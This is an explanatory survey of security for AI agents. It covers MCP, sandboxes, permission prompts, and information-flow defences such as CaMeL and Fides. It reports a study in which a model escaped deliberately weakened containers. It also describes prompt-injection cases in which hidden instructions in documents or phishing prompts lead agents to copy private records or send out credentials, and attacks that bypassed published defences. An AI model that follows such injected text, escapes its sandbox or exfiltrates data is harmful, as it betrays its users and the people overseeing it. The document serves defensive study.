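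A client could also reuse a genuine `requestState` in the wrong place. Servers should include in it the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request, and check all three when the client returns it. The same user can still send the same request twice before the expiry time, so a server that redeems vouchers has to keep its own record of those it has already redeemed.

The protection covers the server's notes but not the user's answer, which the client supplies. A harness set to accept every request for input could therefore confirm the deletion without showing anyone the question.

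### Akamai's concerns about the revision

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri reviewed the design of the revision for Akamai, which sells security services for web traffic. They reported no attacks on deployed servers. SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026) dates their analysis to June 25, about a month before the final release.

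They credit the 2026 revision with ending session ID theft, questions that servers send to users without warning, and weak authentication. The revision deserves less credit for ending weak authentication than they suggest, since MCP adopted OAuth 2.1 in March 2025 and the November 2025 version already required PKCE. They mainly argue that the revision moves security decisions from the protocol to the developers who build on it.

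Their most serious concern is that an attacker could guess an identifier or alter `requestState` and take over another user's task. They acknowledge that the specification requires developers to verify the integrity of this text, but object that it gives them no specific standard for doing so. The objection is partly right, because the specification suggests HMAC and AEAD but lets each server choose its own algorithm and format. More importantly, the specification only recommends tying `requestState` to a particular user. A server could meet the integrity requirement by verifying that it wrote the text, yet still accept one user's text from another user. Standard libraries can reduce the risk of such mistakes. The official Python library, as described in Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, seals the text when it leaves the server and verifies it on return, so developers don't have to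 write that code themselves.

Zavodchik and colleagues also warn about `_meta`, the part of each request that carries the protocol version. A client can add its own unsigned fields there, including a false statement that the user is an administrator. Relying on such a field would be a serious programming error, because the server would grant access based on a claim that any client could make. The specification provides a reliable source for the user's identity in the access token, which the server must validate.

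The first of their two concerns about the new headers is that an attacker could send a header that doesn't match the body. Servers must reject such requests, which addresses the concern if they implement the check. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) applies the same rule to the protocol version and to any arguments copied into headers.

The second is that copied arguments could leak sensitive data. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the headers addresses this less fully, only advising developers not to mark sensitive arguments for copying. Compliant clients must copy whatever the developer has marked, so one careless tool definition can expose the data of everyone who uses the tool.

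The remaining concerns are about optional extensions. MCP Apps lets a server display interactive panels inside an AI application. If an attacker has stored a malicious script in the data a panel shows, the script may run when another user opens it. The specification confines panels to a sandboxed frame, which protects the rest of the application, but Zavodchik and colleagues note that a panel could still show a fake login form or steal the data it displays. The Tasks extension lets a client start a long job and disconnect, so an attacker could exhaust a server's resources with little effort. Both concerns seem sound, but a server can avoid them by not offering these extensions.

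### What an access token leaves undecided

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a contract and file the summary. The client has an access token with `files:read` and `files:write`. The contract contains a hidden instruction to copy the user's tax records into a folder shared with a stranger, and the model requests the copy. The right authorization server issued the token for the right MCP server, and the token covers both operations. The user is allowed to read the tax records and write to the folder. Every check therefore succeeds, even though the user did not want the records copied.

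OAuth establishes which client may use a service on a user's behalf, and with which scopes, but not whether a particular call serves the user's request. The authorization server takes part when the user approves the scopes, but it doesn't receive the conversation that follows. The MCP server receives a tool name and arguments, which may look the same whether the user or a hostile document prompted them.

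Narrow scopes limit the damage. With only `files:read`, the agent in this example could not have copied anything into the shared folder. The security guide recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting others when the agent first needs them. But if a server doesn't state which scopes a request requires, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Scopes also accumulate, because a client asking for a new one should include those it has requested before so that the agent doesn't lose permissions it still needs. An agent that needed write access for one document may therefore still have it when it later opens a hostile one.

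According to the guide, a common mistake is to rely on an access token's scopes without further authorization checks on the server. Such checks can stop the agent from opening another customer's files, but not from misusing files its user is allowed to open. The harness has both the user's request and the proposed call, so it is better placed than the server to compare them, but OAuth does not require it to.

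## How model-written code is run in a sandbox

When a model makes one tool call at a time, the harness can compare each call with the user's request. But it also sends every result back through the model, even results the model only has to pass on to another tool. In 2025 Cloudflare and Anthropic each described a different design, code execution, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools. The harness runs the program, and the model reads only what the program prints or returns. The harness needs a sandbox for this because nobody has reviewed the code, and the model that wrote it may have just read hostile text.

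Developers adopted this design mainly to save tokens. Varda and Pai add that models write code better than they make tool calls, because their training data includes an enormous amount of real code but only a small set of artificial tool calls. They report that agents can therefore handle more tools, and more complex ones, but they give no measurements. Their argument probably weakens as developers train models on more tool use.

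### Moving a transcript from Google Drive to Salesforce

In a post on code execution with MCP, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales lead in Salesforce, a customer database. With direct tool calls, the model requests the document, and the harness adds the whole transcript to the model's input. The model then has to write the transcript again as an argument of the call to Salesforce.

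Anthropic estimates that having the model read the transcript of a two-hour meeting and write it out again could add 50,000 text tokens. That is plausible, since two hours of speech at 150 words a minute comes to 18,000 words, or roughly 24,000 tokens each way. Writing it out is slower because the model has to generate the whole transcript, and it may also make copying errors. A longer document might not fit in the model's input.

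With code execution, the model could write a program like this instead:

```ts
const doc = await gdrive.getDocument({ documentId: "meeting-42" });
await salesforce.updateRecord({
  objectType: "Lead",
  recordId: "lead-7",
  data: { Notes: doc.content }
});
console.log("Transcript attached");
```

The transcript goes from one service to the other through a variable in the execution environment, and the model reads only "Transcript attached". A program can also search a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and print only the five relevant rows, or check a Slack channel repeatedly until a message arrives, without calling the model for each check.

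This can also protect against prompt injection. The model never reads the transcript, so it can't follow an instruction hidden there. However, the program copies the instruction into Salesforce, where the next agent to open the record may read it. The protection also disappears if the user wants a summary, because the model then has to read the transcript.

To protect personal data, Anthropic also suggests that the harness replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before any output reaches the model, and restore the real values when the program passes them to another tool. The program can then import a contact list without the email addresses or phone numbers entering the model's context.

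### The reported savings

Anthropic's best-known figure, a 98.7% drop from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes from loading fewer tool definitions. Many harnesses load every definition before the model starts work. In Anthropic's alternative, each tool is a file in a folder for its server. The model lists the folders and opens only the two files it needs for the transcript task.

Matt Carey, also at Cloudflare, gives a larger figure for an MCP server that covers the company's whole API, which has more than 2,500 endpoints. Offering each endpoint as a separate tool would take about 1.17 million text tokens, while the server's two tools together take about 1,000. Both tools run model-written JavaScript. The code passed to `search` looks through Cloudflare's OpenAPI document and returns the matching entries, and the code passed to `execute` calls the API. In Carey's example, a user asks an agent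 to protect a website from denial-of-service attacks. The model's first search narrows the API to ten operations, and the agent finds and reads the relevant settings in four tool calls.

Both figures are the developers' own examples, and both use a baseline that makes the saving look large. According to Carey, 1.17 million tokens was more than the most advanced models could take as input, so nobody could have used that baseline in practice. The 1,000 tokens cover only the two definitions, and each program and search result uses more.

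Much of the saving also comes from loading tool definitions on demand, which doesn't require code execution. Executor's catalogue search and Claude Code's tool search both do this. Carey objects that someone has to maintain and test the search function, and each definition it finds still takes up room in the context window. The saving on intermediate results, such as the transcript, does depend on running code.

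Anthropic acknowledges that code execution needs a secure environment, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't require. Cloudflare itself recommends ordinary tool calling for a single simple call.

### How Cloudflare's Code Mode works

When a developer connects an MCP server, Cloudflare's software fetches the tool definitions and converts each one into a typed TypeScript function, with the tool's description as a comment. The model receives these functions as text, along with a single tool that accepts a program.

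Varda and Pai show the result for a server that provides documentation about a GitHub project. The inputs have types, but the result types allow almost anything, probably because the server, like most, published no output schemas. So the model has to guess what a result looks like or print one to find out. One of the comments reads, "Always call this tool first if asked about cloudflare/agents." This instruction is harmless, but a poisoned description would reach the model the same way.

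Cloudflare's *Codemode*, the documentation for the feature, which is still in beta, gives an example with two tools, `getWeather` and `sendEmail`. The model writes a program that looks up the weather in London and, if it is sunny, emails the team. The harness runs it as follows:

1. It starts a new isolate, a separate instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and loads the program into it.
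2. The isolate blocks the program's general network functions. It also has no file system and no environment variables, a common place to keep keys.
3. When the program calls `getWeather`, an object inside the isolate passes the tool's name and arguments to the harness outside.
4. The harness calls the tool and passes the result back to the program. If the tool belongs to an MCP server, the harness adds the access token to the request.
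5. When the program finishes, the harness gives its output to the model and discards the isolate. By default, a program may run for no more than 30 seconds.

The object in step 3 is a binding, which lets sandboxed code use one service without general network access or the service's key. More often, a program receives network access and a key, and a filter blocks the destinations it shouldn't reach. Varda and Pai argue that filters work badly because the supervising software can't easily tell which traffic is legitimate, and the model has to guess which requests will get through. A binding instead limits the program to a defined set of functions.

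How much a binding limits the program depends on the functions it provides. The `getWeather` binding allows a single kind of query, but Carey's server provides a function that accepts any method and any path in Cloudflare's API, so the limits come mainly from the permissions the user selected when connecting. Permissions that let the agent strengthen the firewall rules probably also let it weaken them.

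Every tool call still passes through the harness, which could in principle ask the user to approve each one. Code Mode can't yet pause a program for approval, so it leaves out any tool the developer has marked as needing it, and the agent has to call that tool directly. This is cautious, but it depends on the developer marking the right tools, and Cloudflare's example leaves `sendEmail` unmarked.

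### Kinds of sandbox

Cloudflare's isolates suit short JavaScript programs. A coding agent needs a different kind of sandbox because it also uses compilers, package managers and a shell. The main options differ in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or network connection.

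| Sandbox | Shares with the host | Blocks | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 isolate | The kernel, and often a process with other isolates | Files and network, except through bindings | A few milliseconds and megabytes; runs JavaScript, not ordinary programs |
| Process sandbox | The kernel, installed programs and often readable files | Writes outside chosen folders; unapproved network access | Little delay; some programs fail inside it |
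| Container | The kernel | Host files and processes, apart from any the operator shares | Container start-up; a separate set of software to maintain |
| Container with a user-space kernel | The host kernel, reached through a second kernel | The same as a container, plus most direct requests to the host kernel | Slower file and network operations; some incompatible programs |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | Host files and processes, and direct requests to the host kernel | Starting a separate kernel; more memory |

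A program in a process sandbox or an ordinary container sends its requests to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel or overly permissive container settings can let the program escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in each of 18 tasks that used containers with deliberately planted, known weaknesses. An escape counted when the model read a file on the host. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance the paper cites, recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

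A user-space kernel such as gVisor handles most of the program's requests itself, in an ordinary process, and sends a much narrower set to the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes control of that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. Isolates depend on V8 to keep them apart, and a serious flaw in V8 could let one program read another's memory.

Anthropic uses three of these designs, according to its *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code can use a process sandbox on the developer's machine. Claude Cowork, a desktop product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has shared. Anthropic chose the stronger boundary for Cowork partly because office workers can't be expected to judge whether a shell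 command is safe.

The virtual machine caused practical problems. At first, Cowork ran the whole agent inside it, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor what happened inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes this is not the same as live monitoring.

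*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them with one another on a shared benchmark. The usual ranking, with virtual machines as the strongest, therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what each design shares with the host. Buyers also have trouble judging particular products because vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly. Willison (2026) made this complaint while praising Anthropic's account as an exception.

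In Anthropic's experience, the hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's filters were dependable, but a network proxy the company had written itself failed. Bindings deserve similar caution because the code behind them is often new and accepts requests from untrusted programs.

### The default sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, and both use bubblewrap on Linux. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, but Claude Code leaves it off until the user or an administrator enables it. Claude Code's default protection is now the classifier in auto mode, although Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

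Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a likely reason for leaving the sandbox off. Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. Docker, for example, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and many database clients can't connect from it.

Once the sandbox is on, shell commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. They can't change Claude Code's settings files, because a command that edited them could give itself more permissions. The list of permitted internet domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, either a person or the classifier, depending on the mode, decides whether to allow it.

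By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain passwords and keys. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher's phishing message persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but also told it to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt. The model's defences look for actions that depart from the user's wishes, but here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic could stop such an attack. Users who turn on the sandbox still have to list the credential files that commands may not read, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list.

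The sandbox also has several exceptions:

- It covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not Claude's own tools for files and web pages.
- MCP servers on the user's machine run outside it, with the user's full access.
- If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. The user or the classifier normally decides, but a rule that already allows the command also approves the second attempt.
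- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it.

An administrator can disable the last two behaviours. A user can sandbox everything by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, its *Beyond permission prompts* said that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated", but the current documentation warns that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary". For example, the network proxy checks the destination's name but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so a user who permits a broad domain such as github.com gives the agent a place to send stolen data.

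Codex's default settings are stricter than Claude Code's. Network access is off, and on Linux Codex uses a filter called seccomp, optional in Claude Code, to limit the requests a program can make to the kernel. Codex also has a sandbox for native Windows, which Claude Code lacks. Within the project folder, the agent can't change Codex's configuration or the project's version history without leaving the sandbox. If the folder has no version control, OpenAI recommends read-only mode, presumably because mistakes would be harder to undo.

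The cloud version of Codex runs in containers and works in two phases. A setup phase has network access and the user's secrets, so it can install the software the project needs. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. This protects the secrets well, but the agent can't use any service that requires them.

OpenAI supplements Codex's default settings with a policy for its own staff. According to its account of how it runs Codex internally, the policy requires the sandbox, allows access to expected network destinations and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

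### Permission prompts before and after sandboxing

A harness with a reliable sandbox can ask the user for approval less often. Anthropic launched Claude Code with prompts for file writes and commands, and within weeks it noticed approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them carefully. In its usage data, users approved about 93% of prompts, and it later reported a figure of 97%.

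In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. This is largely by design, since Claude Code can run commands inside the sandbox without asking. The figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, or whether the prompts that were removed were the harmless ones.

The approval rate is also weaker evidence of inattention than it appears, because an attentive user would approve nearly all of an agent's requests if nearly all of them were reasonable. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests people approve. Anthropic says that in its testing, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did, which suggests that people miss some.

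In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the task as a whole instead of judging each step. This approach depends on users noticing when something goes wrong, which gets harder as agents write longer commands or work in groups.

One study in Rashidi's survey examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. The study proposes a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate staging area, so that the user can inspect and undo them. This would help with damaged or deleted files, but not with data the agent has already sent elsewhere.

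### What hiding a key protects

Varda and Pai claim that, because bindings hide API keys, "the AI cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". This is nearly true of the keys the harness holds. The program never receives them, so it can't print or send them, even if hostile text determines every line of the code. The claim holds only if the isolate has no exploitable flaw and no tool returns a key in its result. For example, an error message might repeat the request with its credentials, or a document the program reads might contain someone's password.

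Keeping the key outside the sandbox also limits what an attacker gains. An attacker who steals the key can use the service from any computer until someone cancels the key. Code with a binding can use the service only while the program runs and only through the harness, which can record or refuse each call.

But, as with the keys in AWS's vault, the program can still request anything the key allows. If a binding can issue refunds, an attacker whose text controls the program can issue them too, which makes the harness a confused deputy. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* makes the general point that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment provides.

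Blocking internet access doesn't keep data inside the sandbox. In Cloudflare's example, the program calls one tool to read the weather and another to send an email, and makes no network requests itself. If the first tool read private documents instead, a program with the same structure could email them to a stranger without containing a key or breaking any sandbox rule. Both tools would be working as the developer intended.

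Anthropic had a similar problem in Cowork, where hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's files to Anthropic's own service with the attacker's key. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact that service to work. Hiding the user's credentials didn't help, since the attack didn't use them. Anthropic now thinks of each permitted domain as a "capability grant", meaning it gives the agent every function available there. This supports Varda and Pai's argument for bindings over filters, provided the binding offers fewer functions than the domain does.

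Some designs hide the real credential from the agent and also check how the agent uses it. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox contains only a limited credential for git, the version control program. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each git operation, including whether the agent is pushing to the branch chosen for the session, and only then adds the real access token. Hostile text could still make the agent push bad code to that branch, but the proxy would refuse a push to any other branch.

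Claude Code's local sandbox can give commands a placeholder instead of a real key. A proxy substitutes the real key when a request goes to an approved host. If the user doesn't name the hosts for a key, the proxy will substitute it in requests to any domain on the allowed list, so a key for one service may reach another.

A developer can prevent the leak in the email example by making sure the program that reads private documents has no tool for sending data out. But if a user wants the agent to read a contract and email a summary, the program needs tools for both, and the sandbox can't distinguish the summary from a copy of the contract.

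## What security theory says about agents with broad access

In the 1970s, computer scientists described problems like the contract leak in programs that shared one large computer. Their arguments don't depend on how well a particular model resists hostile text, so they should apply to future models too.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out design principles for secure systems. The best known, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder write that this mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the interactions between privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely (passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*,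 2005).

The principle is harder to apply to an agent, because the harness usually grants permissions before anyone knows which files the task will need. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds that the necessary permissions change during the task. In one example, a coding agent adding a timeout setting needs to edit a second file for a few minutes. An ordinary sandbox would leave that file open to the agent for the whole run. The paper's system, Portico, uses a written policy that lists what the agent can access at first, what it may request, and which event ends each grant. When the agent asks for the second file, Portico issues a temporary handle. Once the tests pass, Portico withdraws the handle and rejects any attempt to reuse it. The file's name remains in the conversation but doesn't give the agent access. Portico also ignores the model's stated reasons, so the agent can't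 gain access to a file outside the policy by arguing for it.

Someone still has to write that policy for each task, and Portico is only as good as the policy. Least privilege also can't prevent the contract leak, because the agent needs both the reading tool and the email tool to do what the user asked.

### Confinement

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can see from the output if the program does its job badly, but there is generally no sign if it passes the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

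Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read. Others are much harder to spot. The program could encode data in the bill for its services, or alternate between heavy and light computation so that another program on the machine could read the message from changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, because changes in speed aren't meant to carry information.

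A program that never calls other programs can't leak data through them, but Lampson considered this total isolation impractical. A more workable rule lets a confined program call only programs that are trusted or themselves confined. The customer must also control what goes into channels such as the bill. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, the customer can instead limit how much data it carries.

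Agents have many unintended channels through which data can leak, and even a tool that appears only to read data may also send it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) points out that a tool's web request can carry stolen data, even if it only loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a web search may have effects that outsiders can observe, for example in a site's visitor statistics.

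### The confused deputy and capabilities

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run its compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

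The operating system had checked the request using the kind of rules that Saltzer and Schroeder call an access control list, which records who may use each object. The request came from the compiler, which was allowed to write there. The compiler had authority from both the staff and the user, but no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Hardy's colleagues added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

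Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and authorize the holder to use it. The compiler would have a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it, whereas under the old rules anyone could do so by typing the file's name.

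An agent has a similar weakness. The author of a web page has no authority over the user's mailbox, but the agent may use the user's authority to send something to an email address on the page. SEAgent, one of the papers in Rashidi's survey, treats privilege escalation between agents as a confused deputy problem too. A proxy that misuses a stored OAuth approval is another example.

Cloudflare's bindings work much like capabilities. If a binding could send email only to Ben, an attacker couldn't use it to email anyone else. But a model with two capabilities may use the wrong one because of something it has read. Hardy's compiler didn't have this problem because it was ordinary code, so with separate capabilities it would have written the statistics to the right file every time.

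Access lists can also work if they cover more than the caller's identity. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) built one permission system around handles and another around an access list, and gave both the same checks on callers, resources and transfers. Both blocked all 18 modelled violations, which suggests that the choice of checks matters more than the architecture.

### Combining safe tools

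Tools that are fairly harmless on their own, such as one that reads notes and one that sends email, can leak data when an agent uses them together. A permission system that judges each call separately may approve both, because the leak depends on what the agent carried from one call to the next.

Liu reports that per-call permissions cannot detect sensitive text passed as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. In Liu's tests, session-wide limits stopped such leaks, but only by also refusing unrelated work.

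Reviewing each tool separately can't establish that a catalogue is safe, because tools that are harmless alone can cause harm when used in sequence. A catalogue of 100 tools contains 4,950 pairs, and some harmful sequences need three or more tools. Most pairs are probably harmless, and researchers have measured how common the dangerous ones are in public catalogues.

### When a check is out of date

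A system can change between a permission check and the action it permits. Suppose a user approves a command that runs a script, and another program edits the script before the command starts. The command then runs code the user didn't approve. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

In a related example from Rashidi, Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Rashidi observes that researchers study these races separately from threats to MCP, although both involve the same failure to validate the current state. A tool definition that changes after approval fits this description, except that the gap between approval and use may last for weeks.

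The usual remedy is to check again just before the action. Portico handled requests one at a time in its tests. Santos-Grueiro warns that a version handling several at once would have to recheck each handle immediately before the action. Otherwise, withdrawing a permission would not stop actions that Portico had already approved. Liu's handle-based system similarly rechecks permissions after a user answers an approval question, and it accepts each answer only once.

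### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison proposed a short test for the risk of combining tools, the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once.

MCP makes this easy to get wrong because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Each vendor can secure its own product, but no vendor controls which tools a user combines. Sometimes a single server has all the capabilities an attack needs. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private repositories, and publish data through pull requests.

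The trifecta covers only data theft. A hostile web page could still cause an agent with no private data to delete files or issue refunds. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap and credits Meta with addressing it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
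- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must work under supervision, such as human approval. This requirement was partly inspired by a rule for the Chromium browser project, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019. Under that rule, programmers may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

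Meta describes three ways an email assistant could follow the rule. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems, because hostile text from the web may still be in the model's input.

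Willison objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much to its user. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on the developer's judgment of what counts as sensitive. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether posting to a public forum under the user's name involves a sensitive system.

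The rule also doesn't cover harms that need no attacker, such as an agent's own mistakes, or lesser effects of prompt injection, such as a false answer. Meta lists both limits and adds that a user might approve a warning without reading it. This last weakness is serious because approval is the main option for agents that need all three properties, and Claude Code users approved almost everything.

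Willison and Meta both assume that an attacker can sometimes fool the model. An October 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations supports this. According to Willison, the researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, adapting their attacks to each one. They bypassed all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

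### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Many useful tasks need all three properties. Information-flow control tries to allow these tasks by tracking where each piece of data came from and restricting where it can go.

Willison's Dual LLM pattern of April 2023 was an early step in this direction. A privileged model has tools but never reads untrusted text. It passes that text to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and receives only a reference such as `$email-summary-1`. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers later found in this design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The agent then follows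 its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

DeepMind's system, CaMeL, adds a check on the data. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before it has seen any outside text. If Ana asks an agent to look up a museum's opening time and email it to Ben, the program might be:

```python
page = fetch_page("museum.example/hours")
time = query_quarantined_llm("Find tomorrow's opening time", page)
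send_email(recipient="ben@example.com", body=time)
```

Hostile text on the page can't add a step that reads Ana's private notes, because the program already exists. The text can only affect the value of `time`. CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it, so `time` is marked as coming from `page`. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a security policy. If the recipient's address had also come from the page, the policy could block the email or require Ana's approval.

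CaMeL's developers say it does not fully solve prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain its security policies, and they may tire of frequent approval requests. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on more AI, but he is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

### How labels work in Fides

Microsoft's Fides, built by Costa and colleagues, also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. Unlike CaMeL, it lets that model choose its next step as the work proceeds. Fides labels each piece of data with its integrity (trusted or untrusted) and the set of people who may read it. When Fides combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both may read the result.

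Suppose Ana also has a private note containing the door code to her flat. The labels would be:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Private note | Trusted | Ana |
| Museum's web page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Text based on both the note and the page | Untrusted | Ana |

Fides checks two policies before a tool call. The integrity policy allows an action with consequences, such as sending email, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The confidentiality policy allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

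A simple agent with these labels would be safe but not very useful. Once it had read the museum's page, everything the model produced would count as untrusted, and the integrity policy would block even the email Ana asked for. Fides therefore puts the page in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. An isolated model extracts the opening time into another variable, and the planning model passes that variable to the email tool. The decision to send an email and the choice of Ben as recipient come from Ana's request, so they remain trusted. If a developer writes the integrity policy to require a trusted call and recipient but allow untrusted text in the message, Fides sends the email.

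If the page contains a hidden instruction to email Ana's note to a stranger, the planning model never reads it. The isolated model might follow the instruction, but it has no tools and no access to the note. The attacker can still make the isolated model return a false opening time.

Suppose Ana asks the agent to include the door code. The message combines the note and the page, so only Ana may read it, and the confidentiality policy blocks the email to Ben. The label doesn't record that Ana wanted to send it. She could add Ben to the note's permitted readers. A developer could also drop the confidentiality policy and keep the strict integrity policy, assuming that a request made without untrusted influence is intentional. The agent would then have to send the door code separately from the museum's text.

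In some tasks, the planning model needs information from the page. If Ana writes "email Ben if the museum is closed tomorrow", the isolated model can return only yes or no. A policy may allow this because the page then controls a single bit. Hostile text could cause or prevent the email but couldn't change the recipient.

### The guarantee and its cost

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy. If any sequence of actions the agent has performed is applied unchanged to two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, an observer who can read only public data must see the same result both times. Secret data therefore can't flow directly into a public place.

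The observer might still learn something from which actions the agent chose. If the agent searches for a cancer clinic after reading a medical file, the search reveals something about the file even if it contains none of its text. Fides doesn't prevent these leaks or leaks through timing. A stricter property, non-interference, would also rule out leaks through the choice of actions, but the agent could then use almost no tools with public effects after reading a secret.

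Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and messaging. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every prompt injection attack in the benchmark. Some attacks succeeded when the policy checks were turned off, so hiding text in variables was not enough on its own.

With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with the o1 reasoning model. The basic agent in this comparison must have been subject to the same kind of checks, because Fides completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent with the checks off, and turning them on can only block more actions. Compared with an unprotected agent, Fides with the checks on therefore probably completes over 6.3% fewer tasks. Both models are now old, and the larger gain with o1 suggests that stronger models make better use of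 variables.

### What the guarantee assumes

Fides treats the user's messages, the models and the tool descriptions as trusted. Trusting tool descriptions is a large assumption for an agent that uses unfamiliar MCP servers, because a poisoned description would reach the planning model with a trusted label. The tools must also label their results correctly. If an email tool marked every message in the inbox as trusted, Fides would follow its rules and still let an attacker direct the agent. The policies must be correct too, and according to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy.

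A proof about a design can't establish that a particular product meets these conditions. Engineers have to inspect and test the product, including any way a tool call might bypass the checks.

Theory also cannot estimate how often attacks happen. An agent with all three parts of the lethal trifecta may never encounter hostile text, or its model may not act on it. Tests of permission systems can have the same limitation. In Liu's main benchmark, a script always attempts the forbidden action, so the benchmark measures whether the system blocks the action but not how often a real model would attempt it.

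## Experiments on how often agents obey malicious tools

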